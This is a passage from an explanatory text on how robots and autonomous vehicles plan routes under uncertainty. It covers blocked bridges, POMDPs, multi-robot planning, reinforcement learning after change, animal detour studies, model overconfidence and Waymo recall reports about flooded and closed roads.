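Going by B always takes 12 minutes. The two routes take the same time on average when p = 4/7, or about 0.57, and A is faster on average when p is lower. At p = 0.5, going by A takes 11.5 minutes on average, so the vehicle should try the bridge even though it will be shut half the time.

The threshold depends on how quickly the vehicle can recover from a blocked route. Without the road between A and B, a vehicle that found the bridge shut would have to return to S, and the trip would take 20 minutes. A would be the better choice only while p is below 1/3. The threshold also depends on where the vehicle discovers the blockage. *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026) assumes that a robot sees a blockage only on reaching the damaged point. If the road between A and B were available but the damage were halfway across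 the bridge, the vehicle would drive 2 minutes out from A and 2 back, for a total trip of 19 minutes, and the threshold would fall to 4/11, or about 0.36.

When many roads might be blocked, exact answers of this kind are available only for special maps. *Route Planning under Uncertainty* gives efficient methods for networks of one-way roads without loops and for networks whose routes share no roads.

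### What information is worth

Suppose the vehicle could learn the state of the bridge before leaving S. It would take the bridge if it was open (8 minutes) and go by B if it was not (12 minutes). At p = 0.5 that averages 10 minutes, compared with 11.5 without the information. The value of the information is therefore 1.5 minutes, and the vehicle should wait up to that long for a reliable answer from a camera, another vehicle or a person.

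When p is below 4/7, the value is 3p minutes, because knowing saves 3 minutes whenever the bridge is shut. When p is above 4/7, the value is 4(1 − p) minutes, because knowing saves 4 minutes whenever the bridge is open. The value is highest, about 1.7 minutes, at p = 4/7, where the two routes have the same expected time.

A report that may be wrong is worth less. Say p is 0.5 and the vehicle receives a traffic report that is right 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report of "shut" raises the probability to

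0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8,

and the vehicle goes by B in 12 minutes. A report of "open" lowers it to 0.2, and the vehicle goes by A in 9.4 minutes on average. The overall average is 10.7 minutes, so the report is worth 0.8 minutes. If the report were right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability would never rise above 0.55. The vehicle would go by A whatever it heard, and the report would be worth nothing.

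Sometimes a robot has to travel to get information. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (Lee and Ornik, 2026) describes a robot that can climb to high ground, where it sees distant paths as well as adjacent ones. The planner first samples many possible sets of blockages and finds the shortest route for each. A path that appears on many of these routes is worth observing. The planner then scores each candidate route by adding up the worth of everything the robot would see along it, multiplying that total by a weight λ, and subtracting the route's length. When λ = 0, the planner picks the shortest route.

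Lee and Ornik tested their planner on a grid with narrow corridors between plateaus. Climbing onto a plateau had a cost of 3, any other step had a cost of 1, and each critical path was blocked with probability 0.5. Over 128 runs, the shortest-path planner had an average cost of 43.75 with a standard deviation of 16.05, while their planner averaged 36.00 with a standard deviation of 6.00. An older method that works through every possible combination of blockages had a cost of 34.00 every time, but took 11 seconds per run instead of about 0.1. They estimate that it would need 100 hours per run for maps with up to 24 blocked paths. Their own planner depends on a good choice of λ, which they set in advance for the test environment.

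### Planning with beliefs

The general model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states (the vehicle is at A and the bridge is shut, for example), actions with costs, and observations. It also specifies T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o once there. The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

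b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ b(s) T(s′ | s, a)

The sum over all states s accounts for how the world may have changed. The factor O accounts for what the agent has just observed, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The probability that the bridge is shut changes with time as well as with traffic reports. Suppose a report has raised it to 0.8, but a shut bridge has a 10 per cent chance of reopening in each minute and an open one stays open. The drive to A takes 4 minutes, by which time the probability has fallen to 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.52. That is below the threshold of 4/7, so the vehicle should head for the bridge even though it is probably shut now.

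The best policy then satisfies

V(b) = min over a of [C(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

where V(b) is the lowest average cost of finishing the task from belief b, C(b, a) is the expected immediate cost of action a, and the sum covers every observation that might follow. The formula takes the value of information into account automatically. Looking at the bridge costs something now and pays off if it leads to beliefs with a lower V.

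Solving the equation exactly is rarely feasible. The number of states doubles with each road that might be blocked, beliefs vary continuously, and each further step multiplies the number of possible histories. Even the Canadian Traveller Problem with known probabilities, a simple POMDP in which roads never change and observations are never wrong, is PSPACE-complete. Practical planners therefore sample some possible futures, or keep an up-to-date belief but use a simpler planning method.

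Choi, Stagg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning*, use the simpler approach for a drone that maps hazards such as wildfire. The drone starts from imprecise reports, updates a grid of probabilities as it flies, and replans the rest of its path when those probabilities have changed and it has enough range left. Across 48 simulated scenarios, replanning produced a more accurate final map than the best plan fixed in advance. The improvement over the starting map was 15.9 per cent larger, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

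### Many robots with one belief: MAGIC

The problem is harder when robots share a building, because their plans must also avoid collisions. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (Parimi, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGIC, a system for teams of up to 800 robots. Its main assumption is that blockages cluster. If a pallet has fallen in one spot, the spots next to it are more likely to be blocked too. All the robots share one belief map, so when one robot sees that a location is blocked, the whole team lowers its estimate of the probability that nearby unseen locations are passable.

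MAGIC then converts the beliefs into ordinary travel costs. A step that would use an uncertain location costs

b × 1 + (1 − b) × D

where b is the estimated probability that the step is possible, 1 is its normal cost and D is the length of the shortest way round it. A standard planner for many robots uses these costs, and the system updates them after each new observation. On the four-place map, the same formula gives the bridge a cost of 4(1 − p) + 11p, so the route by A costs 8 + 7p, which is exactly right. On larger maps it is an approximation, because the way round may also be blocked and because a robot may have a better alternative than returning to the far end of the same step.

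In tests with 10 robots, Parimi and colleagues compared each method with an optimal planner that knew every blockage. When 30 per cent of locations were uncertain, MAGIC's total travel cost was 3.6 per cent above the optimum. The figure was 9.4 per cent for optimistic replanning, which treats unseen locations as free, and 14.9 per cent for MAPF-IM, an earlier system that adds a fixed penalty for uncertain locations. When none of the uncertain locations was actually blocked, optimistic replanning matched the optimum, while MAGIC was 2.9 per cent above it because of its caution.

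MAGIC had a lower cost than MAPF-IM in 96.3 per cent of cases. Against optimistic replanning, the stronger competitor, its average cost reduction was between 0.5 and 4 per cent, and was smallest for the largest teams. These averages include only runs that both methods completed, and MAGIC often completed fewer. With one planner and 200 robots, MAGIC finished 74 per cent of runs, while optimistic replanning finished 95 per cent. Parimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAGIC's extra computation, which used up the time limit. For a large team in a building with many alternative routes, assuming that unseen locations are free may be good enough.

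### Waiting or taking the detour

The Canadian Traveller Problem assumes that a blocked road stays blocked, but many blockages are temporary. A vehicle at A that finds the bridge shut can immediately take the detour, which adds 7 minutes, or wait for the bridge to reopen.

If the vehicle has no idea when the bridge will reopen, it can wait 7 minutes and then leave. If the bridge reopens within that time, waiting was the best choice. If it doesn't, the total delay is 14 minutes, when leaving at once would have kept it to 7. The delay is therefore never more than twice the best possible, and no other fixed waiting time has as good a guarantee. If the vehicle gives up after 3 minutes and the bridge reopens just then, the delay is 10 minutes instead of 3. If it gives up after 10, the delay can be 17 minutes instead of 7.

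A known distribution of reopening times changes the answer. Suppose the remaining time is exponentially distributed with an average of m minutes, so that the chance of reopening in the next minute is the same however long the vehicle has already waited. The average delay for a vehicle that gives up after W minutes is

m + (7 − m)e^(−W/m)

If m is below 7, the average delay keeps falling as W grows, and the vehicle should wait as long as it takes. If m is above 7, it should leave at once. With m = 20, leaving at once adds 7 minutes, while waiting up to 7 minutes before leaving adds 10.8 on average. Waiting for a limited time makes sense with other distributions. If half of all closures last 2 minutes and the rest last for hours, the vehicle should wait 2 minutes and then leave, which gives an average delay of 5.5 minutes.

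The same reasoning applies before the vehicle gets to A. In *Dynamic Vehicle Path-Planning in the Presence of Traffic Events*, Meuser, Stavrakakis and Fernández Anta (2019) compute the expected travel time of each road at every junction, using the chance that a distant blockage will have cleared by the time the vehicle reaches the next junction. If a vehicle at S receives a report that the bridge has just shut, and closures last m minutes on average, the bridge will still be shut on arrival with probability e^(−4/m). This probability is below 4/7 when m is less than about 7.1 minutes, and the vehicle should then head for A. In simulation, rerouting everyone immediately worked poorly for short events, and waiting until the last possible junction worked poorly for long ones, while their method adapted to both.

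A robot can also learn how long blockages last. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe a robot that keeps a separate record for each type of obstacle, such as people and chairs. From the record it estimates S(W), the probability that the obstacle is still there after W seconds, and chooses the W that minimises the expected time to the goal:

J(W) = Σ P(c) · A_clear(c) + S(W) · A_avoid(W)

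The sum covers every clearance time c up to W. P(c) is the probability that the obstacle clears at c, A_clear(c) is the total time to the goal in that case, and A_avoid(W) is the total time if the robot stops waiting at W and takes another route.

The record has gaps, because a robot that leaves never sees when the obstacle moved. OSCAR handles these cases with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics. Suppose the robot has met five chairs. One moved after 10 seconds, the robot gave up on another after 20, and a third moved after 30. After the first chair moves, the estimated probability that a chair stays longer than 10 seconds is 4/5. At 30 seconds, one of the three chairs still under observation moved, so the probability that a chair stays longer than 30 seconds is 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.53. The chair that the robot gave up on counts only for the 20 seconds the robot watched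 it. In one test, leaving out obstacles the robot had given up on made it underestimate the average remaining time by 16 per cent.

Sahak and colleagues simulated 1,000 trips in each of 100 runs:

| Rule | Average time to goal (s) | Of which waiting (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 218.2 | 186.2 |
| Always reroute | 264.7 | 0 |
| Wait for people, reroute for anything else | 210.5 | 29.0 |
| OSCAR without memory of earlier blockages | 185.9 | 149.8 |
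| OSCAR | 160.7 | 121.9 |
| OSCAR with the true distributions | 159.3 | 121.7 |

The experimenters also tried a rule that replanned at once and never reused a blocked path during that trip, as if it were solving the Canadian Traveller Problem. It reached the goal within an hour in only 13.1 per cent of trips, because it ruled out every route. A real robot then made 50 trips through a university atrium and got faster with experience. The experimenters placed and removed most of the obstacles there according to their own distributions, so the trial is a better test of the robot's learning than of how long people really leave chairs in corridors. OSCAR uses one blockage rate for the whole map and doesn't allow for the chance to replan again during a detour.

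For a closure, such an estimate can help a vehicle decide how long to wait, but not whether it may pass.

### Moving the obstacle

A robot with an arm can also move what blocks it. *Navigate or Relocate?* (Zhang, Zhu and Kantaros, 2026) considers a robot in an unfamiliar building where boxes may block the way, and where an open route may exist in a part it hasn't seen. The robot computes two routes to the goal, assuming for both that unseen space is free. It plans a detour route around the boxes it has found, and a clearing route that can pass through any of those boxes it could reach and move.

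The robot keeps driving if the clearing route crosses no boxes, if the detour route reaches the goal entirely through known space, or if both routes enter unseen space at the same point. Otherwise, moving boxes would open a way that driving alone can't reach, so the robot plans which boxes to move, in what order and where to put them. The planner simulates sequences of moves, using a language model's suggestions for which box to try next. The robot carries out only the first move before reconsidering.

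In a simulated house with 30 boxes, where moving 3 was enough, the robot moved 3.9 on average and took 459 seconds. A method that moved the boxes on its route one after another, without planning a sequence, moved 22.4 and took 1,053 seconds. In the hardest of the four cases, the robot moved 9.9 boxes and the other method moved 45.3. In the first case, the robot moved 7.5 boxes when random suggestions replaced the language model's and 4.6 when it relied on the language model alone, so mixing the two worked best. All these tests assumed a correct map. With a simulated camera and realistic mapping software, the robot reached the goal in 84 per cent of 25 trials, and the failures came from misplaced or merged boxes on its map.

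The rule checks whether moving a box would open a new way through, but it doesn't compare the time needed to move the box with the time needed to go around it. If a box that takes 2 minutes to move is blocking the bridge, and the robot already knows the way by B, the robot will take the 7-minute detour. Earlier methods did compare the two options, using weights that their designers had to set by hand. Zhang and colleagues avoid setting those weights, but their robot takes some needless detours.

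### Average costs and rare disasters

The best choice also depends on what the designer wants to minimise. If the bridge is shut one time in ten, the two routes from S compare as follows:

| Measure | By A | By B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.7 min | 12 min | A |
| Average of the slowest tenth of trips | 15 min | 12 min | B |
| Longest possible trip | 15 min | 12 min | B |
| Worst ratio to the best route in hindsight | 1.25 | 1.5 | A |

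An ambulance service with a 13-minute limit might reasonably choose B, even though it is slower nine times out of ten. The competitive ratio in the last row does not depend on p, so A has the better ratio even when the bridge is almost certainly shut, which shows that a good ratio is not the same as caution. Lee and Ornik mention another compromise from earlier work, which minimises a weighted sum of the average and the standard deviation.

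For ordinary delays, the average is usually a sensible measure, because over thousands of trips a fleet gains more on the good days than it loses on the bad ones. The same reasoning does not hold for disasters. If the bridge is open but under shallow water, and one crossing in 10,000 ends with the vehicle swept away, then over 10,000 trips going by A saves 40,000 minutes, about 667 hours, but loses one vehicle on average, perhaps with people inside.

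A planner that minimises average cost can deal with this only if someone counts the loss as a number of minutes. If that number is below 40,000, the planner chooses the bridge, and if it is above, the planner chooses B. The choice then also depends on the probability of a loss, 1 in 10,000, which the fleet could hardly estimate from its own experience before losing its first vehicle. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, the fleet would lose ten vehicles over the same 10,000 trips.

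The designer can instead add a hard constraint that the vehicle never enters water of unknown depth, and let the planner minimise the average time among the remaining routes. This adds 4 minutes to each trip when the water turns out to be harmless. It also makes perception the difficult part, since the constraint protects the vehicle only if its software recognises the water.

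## How does a learning agent adapt when the world has changed?

A planner that compares a flooded bridge with a detour needs travel times, a probability of closure and a penalty for losing a vehicle. People can supply these numbers, but an agent can also learn from its own trips. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns which actions lead to the largest total. If the reward for driving along a road is minus the number of minutes it takes, the fastest route has the largest total. When the roads change, the agent's experience still reflects how they used to be.

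### Q-learning and a shut bridge

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a number Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The number estimates the total reward if the agent takes that action now and the best available action at every later step. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for correcting the estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

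Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and the maximum covers every action a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference each update corrects. The discount γ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Suppose a vehicle has practised for a long time on the four-place map, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. At A, the bridge has a value of −4 and the road to B has a value of −11. At S, going to A has a value of −8 and going to B has a value of −12. Then the bridge shuts, and each attempt to cross it takes one minute and leaves the vehicle at A. After the first attempt, the new evidence is −1 + (−4) = −5, so the bridge's value moves from −4 to −4.5. Each further failure lowers it by 0.5. It takes 14 failures for the value to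 reach −11, when the bridge and the road to B look equally good.

The values at S are still out of date. A vehicle that always takes the action with the highest value heads for A on the next two trips too, and the value of going there falls from −8 to −11.5 and then to −13.25. On the trip after that, it goes by B. D* Lite found the detour after a single observation because it had a map. Q-learning has no record of where each road leads, so it can't infer how one closure affects the rest of the network.

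### Rehearsing with a learned model

Richard Sutton proposed a way to combine the two in 1990. His Dyna agents learn a world model while they act, and use it to plan at the same time. The simplest version, Dyna-Q, repeats three steps:

1. Take an action and apply the Q-learning update to the result.
2. Record in the model which state and reward followed.
3. Pick a recorded action at random and apply the same update to its recorded result, as if it had just happened again. Do this n times.

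After one failed attempt at the bridge, the software has recorded that trying to cross takes a minute and leads back to A. It can then simulate the other 13 failures and the two wasted trips from S in a fraction of a second.

Sutton and Barto measured the benefit of rehearsal in a maze with 47 positions. An agent without rehearsal took about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route. With 5 rehearsed updates per real step it took about 5 trips, and with 50 it took 3. Without rehearsal, the agent learned only the last move before the goal from its first successful trip, and about one more move from each later trip.

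### Two mazes that change

Rehearsal helps only to the extent that the agent's model is accurate. Sutton and Barto tested what happens when the model becomes inaccurate, using two mazes in which a barrier separates the start from the goal.

In the blocking maze, the Dyna-Q agent first learned a short path around the right-hand end of the barrier. After 1,000 steps, the experimenters closed that path and opened a longer one on the left. The agent wandered behind the barrier for a while without earning any reward, then found the new opening. Its model had been too optimistic, since it still included the closed path. An agent tends to correct this kind of error because it keeps trying the path and finds that it is closed.

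In the shortcut maze, the only path at first went around the left end of the wall. After 3,000 steps a shorter path opened on the right, and the old one stayed open. Dyna-Q never switched, because its model still had a wall on the right and nothing on its usual route contradicted that. More rehearsal only strengthened its preference for the old path. Random exploration helped little. If a tenth of an agent's actions are random and spread evenly over four directions, the chance of any particular unplanned move is 1 in 40, and the chance of five such moves in a row is about 1 in 100 million.

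Shakey's monitoring program had the same blind spot, since it checked only whether the old plan could still work. Sutton and Barto's remedy, Dyna-Q+, keeps count of the time τ since the agent last tried each action. During rehearsal it replaces the recorded reward r with

r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. Suppose a vehicle chooses every day between a road that takes 12 minutes and one that took 20 when it last drove there, because of roadworks. With κ equal to 1 minute and τ in days, the bonus for the second road reaches 8 minutes on day 64, and the two roads look equally good. Soon afterwards the vehicle tries the second road again. If the roadworks have gone, it keeps using that road. If not, it has lost 8 minutes, τ goes back to zero, and it waits about two months before the next check. Boss's shrinking penalty for blocked roads had a similar effect.

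The bonus works better than random exploration because it is included in the rehearsed updates. These pass the bonus back from each state to the one before, so the agent can plan a long sequence of moves to reach something it hasn't tried for a while. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, and it also did better than Dyna-Q before either maze changed. In the shortcut maze, its lead narrowed slightly before the change, presumably because it kept using steps on checks that found nothing.

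### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

A bad experiment in a maze wastes a few steps, but the same exploration bonus would be dangerous on a road because it depends on how long ago the agent tried an action, not on what the action might do. If the authorities had closed a road for months, the vehicle wouldn't have driven on it in that time, so the closed road would have one of the largest bonuses on the map.

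A penalty for dangerous actions only delays the problem. The bonus exceeds a penalty of P once τ exceeds (P/κ)². With a penalty of 10,000, κ = 1 and ten time steps per second, that takes about 116 days. Untried actions are a worse problem, because Dyna-Q+ initially assumes that they leave the agent where it is, with a reward of zero. If a vehicle has never driven into floodwater, its model would therefore predict that doing so is harmless.

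Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example shows how much exploration can lower an agent's score, even without a bonus. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to another, losing 1 point per step and 100 if it steps off a cliff along the bottom edge. It takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, the agent learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and keeps falling off because the method calculates values as if every later action will be the best one. A related method, Sarsa, updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, including the random ones. With Sarsa, the agent learns a longer route away from the edge and scores better during training, though it still has to fall off the cliff to learn where it is.

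Safe exploration is the part of reinforcement learning that tries to keep agents from having to learn through harmful mistakes. The simplest method is to apply hard constraints first, so that the exploration bonus affects only the choice among permitted actions. A more ambitious method starts with actions that people know to be safe and adds a new one only when there is good evidence that the agent could recover from it. Developers can also let the agent make its mistakes in a simulator, or train it on records of other drivers' mistakes.

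An agent can often get the information it needs without taking the risk. To find out whether the bridge has reopened, the vehicle can drive to A and look without going onto the bridge. If the bridge is still shut, the check adds three minutes to the trip, which is acceptable from time to time.

### What three kinds of learner must relearn

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it stores how good each action is but not where it leads. A model-based learner stores where each action leads and computes the values when it has to choose. Between them is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed. It stores a table M, in which M(s, s′) is the number of future visits to state s′ that the agent should expect when it starts from s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less. The value of a state is then

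V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

where w(s′) is the reward available at s′ and the sum covers all states. For a vehicle that always drives S–A–G, the row for S contains visits to A and G but none to B.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, worked out how each learner responds to a change:

| Learner | If a road shuts | If the reward at the goal changes |
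|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Relearn the values along the whole route by travelling it | Relearn the values along the whole route by travelling it |
| Successor representation | Relearn the expected visits along the whole route by travelling it | Relearn one reward |
| Model-based | Relearn one road, then recompute | Relearn one reward, then recompute |

The researchers tested this in a simulated maze where the agent had first learned the shortest path. They then put a barrier on that path and repeatedly placed the agent just in front of it, so that the agent learned about the blockage only there. Back at the start, the model-based learner immediately took the detour. The learner with the original successor representation walked towards the barrier whatever its settings, because only the row for the position next to the barrier had changed. The rows for earlier positions still predicted visits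 to the states beyond the barrier.

Adding some model-based computation did fix this. One version of the successor representation stores single steps and recomputes M before every choice. It solved the detour, but it still computed M as if the agent would follow its old policy everywhere else, so the agent could ignore a larger reward in a part of the maze it had learned to avoid. Another version replays stored experiences between choices, as Dyna does, and uses the best action at each replayed step. With 10,000 replayed steps, it also solved this second problem. When there was too little time for replay, it could still adapt to a changed reward, while Dyna-Q could not adapt to any change without fresh experience.

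The successor representation lets an agent choose actions quickly, with one multiplication and one addition per state and no search. But it needs a lot of memory, since a map with 10,000 places requires a table with 100 million entries. The time saved doesn't justify the memory for a vehicle that can search in milliseconds, though an animal's brain may be under different constraints.

### Detours by rats and people

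Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran the classic detour experiment with rats in 1930. Three paths led to food: a short one (P1), a medium one (P2) and a long one (P3). P1 and P2 shared the last stretch. The rats preferred P1, and when a block closed its first part, they went back and took P2. Then the experimenters moved the block to the shared stretch. Most of the rats went straight to P3, as if they had worked out that the block closed P2 as well. If they had learned only a ranking of the paths, they would have tried P2 next.

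*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* reproduces this behaviour in 40 simulated rats. They had 12 trials in the open maze and 156 with a block in place before the final test on day 15. This practice matters for the interpretation because by then the rats knew every path well and only the position of the block was new.

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, made the changes much more frequent. Nine rats searched for a hidden goal on a platform of 10 by 10 squares, and 18 people did the same in virtual reality. Once they had learned where the goal was, the experimenters removed squares to create gaps that forced a detour. There were 25 layouts with ten trials each, and each trial lasted at most 45 seconds. The researchers ran model-free, model-based and successor-representation learners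 through the same layouts, after training them on the routes that each person or rat had taken earlier.

The model-based learner reached the goal most often and the model-free learner least often. The model-free learner got worse during each set of ten trials because the later starting points required longer detours and it kept returning to its old route. The model-based learner sometimes chose badly at the start of a new layout, when its model still described the old one, and had to explore before its planning became useful.

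The successor representation best explained 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials, although another learner performed better. People's routes were closer to those of the model-based learner in the first five trials of each layout, and closer to those of the successor representation after that. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning takes effort, so people fall back on stored predictions once they are doing well enough. They also note that rats may choose routes that keep them safe from predators, which none of the three learners took into account.

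Saving computation this way makes people slower to adjust. Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty revising their choices when the connections between states change, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*. An engineer has no reason to copy that weakness if the vehicle has enough computing power to make a new plan.

### When a remembered map is worth having

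A model-based learner still needs a model that is roughly right, and in a world that changes every day, some of the model will always be wrong. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the world can change while a remembered map stays useful. A simulated agent leaves home every day to find food on a 15-by-15 grid. Barriers fill 30 per cent of the cells, and a tenth of the barriers move each night. The agent sees only the adjacent cells. It works out its position by counting its moves, but 2 per cent of those moves go wrong without its noticing.

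The mapping agent stores what it saw in each cell and on which day, and learns how reliable memories of each age are. If a tenth of the barriers move each night, it learns that a barrier it saw yesterday is still there about 90 per cent of the time. To plan, it samples a possible map from these probabilities and runs A* on it. When an unexpected barrier blocks it, it samples a new map and plans again. If it can't find a plan, or has followed one for too long, it explores the cells it has visited least that day.

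Madani and colleagues compared it with simpler agents, each of which also switched to some form of exploration when its main method failed. Two of them had a sense like smell, which told them which moves led closer to the food. Each agent lived through 20 days in each of 50 worlds:

| Main method | Exploration | Mean steps | Median | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | Random | 200 | 37 | 3,300 |
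| Follow the smell | Least-visited cells | 99 | 33 | 1,800 |
| Repeat yesterday's path | Least-visited cells | 209 | 155 | 1,700 |
| Map and replan | Least-visited cells | 80 | 35 | 1,700 |
| Full knowledge of the world | None | 15.5 | 14 | 51 |

The map accounts for only part of the drop from 200 steps to 80, because better exploration alone brings the smell-following agent down to 99. But the mapping agent had no sense of smell and had to find the food from scratch on the first day. Excluding roughly the first day, it averaged 50 steps. An agent with both a map and a sense of smell averaged 56 over all the days. The medians for the map and for smell are almost the same, so the map's advantage over smell with random exploration comes mostly from avoiding very bad days.

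Repeating yesterday's path was the worst method in the table, since a single new barrier can block it. The map was useful only while the agent kept updating it, and performance got worse when the experimenters froze the agent's memory after day 10. In a separate test without movement errors, the food alternated between two corners. The agent averaged 178 steps when it kept one day of memories and 28 when it kept two.

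Uncertainty about position hurt the mapping agent more than moving barriers did. With no movement errors, it could be more than 30 times as efficient as the agent that followed the smell and explored at random. Its advantage shrank as errors became more frequent, and eventually the simpler agent did better, because a map is of little use to an agent that doesn't know its own position. The comparison also favours the mapping agent because Madani and colleagues did not count how much computation each agent needed.

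On a grid with no barriers and no changes, a deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning) took an average of 80 steps to reach the food over 20 days, and it needed about 200 days to bring the average down to 20 steps. With barriers in 10 per cent of the cells, its learning became unstable, and in some worlds it took tens of thousands of steps. A network like this can do well after long training in a simulator, but these results suggest that it learns too slowly to keep up with changes that happen overnight.

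### Robots in unfamiliar situations

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training usually ends before the robot starts work, so the robot does not learn from changes it meets on the job. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a system's training data and the situations it meets in use.

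In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how changes in the surroundings affect a simulated robot arm that plugs chargers into a power strip. An existing model called π0 succeeded in 68.9 per cent of attempts in the arrangements it had trained on, and in 26.7 per cent when the charger's position, the charger's shape or the strip's colour was new.

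Their own system, VINE, adds a planner to π0. The planner proposes sequences of subgoals, predicts the scene after each one, and estimates the probability that the sequence will succeed. It learns these probabilities from both successful and failed demonstrations by people operating the robot by remote control. Almost half of the 450 plug demonstrations were failures, so the robot learns about some mistakes without having to make them, which is a goal of safe exploration. VINE's success rate fell from 80 per cent on familiar plug tasks to 42.2 per cent on unfamiliar ones, though it did better than π0 on both.

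VINE makes its plan before the robot moves, so it could not respond if the plan began to go wrong. Park and colleagues added a monitor that measures how much the network's proposed movements vary within a short stretch of the task. When the variance is high, the monitor lowers the score of the current plan, and the robot switches to the next best one. In one run, the robot had to put an item into a drawer with a box in the way. The robot began to push the box aside, but the variance rose, so it switched to lifting the box out onto the table, which worked. In unfamiliar versions of this task, the monitor raised the success rate from 67.5 to 74.0 per cent without retraining. π0 alone achieved 57.5 per cent.

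The comparison was with a robot that never replanned, so it doesn't show whether high variance is a better trigger than a fixed schedule, which is what Suganda and Hu tested for CERT-Replan. Park and colleagues also had to set the threshold by hand for each task, and they write that the extra computation limits real-time use. In the plug task, planning took 24 to 33 seconds, depending on how many alternatives VINE considered at each step. That delay may be acceptable for packing a drawer, but not for a vehicle in traffic.

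### Why confidence can stay high when the model is wrong

This kind of trigger works only if the network's uncertainty rises when the network is likely to fail. It often doesn't, because the network computes both its answer and its confidence from the same learned patterns.

Suppose software has learned from photographs to judge whether a road is passable, and that smooth surfaces in those photographs were usually good asphalt. For a surface with smoothness x, it gives the probability that the road is passable as

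1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The smoothest road in the training photographs had x = 1, which gives a confidence of 88 per cent. Calm floodwater is smoother than any asphalt. If it has x = 5, the software's confidence is 99.995 per cent. The formula fits the training data well, but its confidence keeps rising outside that data, where it has never been tested. Large neural networks are far more complicated, but they can extrapolate in the same way.

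Developers can check whether a system is calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 90 per cent likely happen 90 per cent of the time. Good calibration on familiar roads is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Developers also commonly train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This fails when the networks all learned from the same photographs and all associate smoothness with asphalt.

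Planning can make overconfidence worse. Suppose ten detours all take 12 minutes, and a model estimates their times with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The planner picks the detour with the lowest estimate, which will be about 8.9 minutes on average. Picking the lowest estimate favours detours whose times the model has underestimated, even though the model is unbiased overall. Sutton and Barto describe the same effect in Q-learning, which takes the maximum over uncertain values, and call it maximization bias. VINE's success rate on unfamiliar plug tasks rose from 28.9 to 44.4 per cent as it considered up to four alternatives per step, then fell to 40.0 per cent with five. This effect may be one reason for the drop, though a drop that small could also be chance.

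A more dependable check compares predictions with what happens. Madani's mapping agent did this whenever it looked at a cell it remembered, and CERT-Replan did it when it widened its safety margins after poor predictions. Both systems could be wrong a few times and still correct themselves. A vehicle that finds out how deep the water is by driving into it may be unable to act on what it learns, so it needs evidence from another source before it enters, such as a flood warning, a depth gauge or a person who can see the road.

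## Why do driverless cars sometimes enter roads that are closed?

A flood warning or a depth gauge helps only if the software responds to it correctly. On 20 April 2026 an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo also reported at least 24 incidents on closed stretches of freeway that year.

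These cases have different causes. In some, the software failed to recognise the closure, while in others it may have recognised the closure but given more weight to something else. Another recall, which followed a collision at a junction, concerned cars that stopped for a police officer but then started moving again.

### The flooded road

Much of the public record comes from recall reports. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and must fix it. This is called a recall even when the fix is a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit. In Waymo's view, a voluntary software recall commits the company to a fix but does not require it to take its fleet off the road (Quartz, 2026).

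In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo said that on faster roads a car could slow down without stopping when it detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. This happened on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, which Quartz places in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather.

The car detected the water, so the fault lay in what it did next. Waymo left the cause blank on the form, but a plausible explanation is that the software scored every hazard by the speed of impact, so it slowed down and carried on. Slowing down is a good compromise for many hazards. At half the speed, a car has more time to steer round debris, and hits it with a quarter of the energy if it can't. But a car that enters deep water slowly can still float or stall.

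Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This hard constraint on routes protects even a car that would make the wrong choice on reaching floodwater. However, it also keeps cars off roads that turn out to be dry, and it can't help with a flood that the weather controls miss. Waymo called the measure interim and was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA (2026) required Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

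### Work zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By April 2026, its cars were entering stretches of freeway closed for construction.

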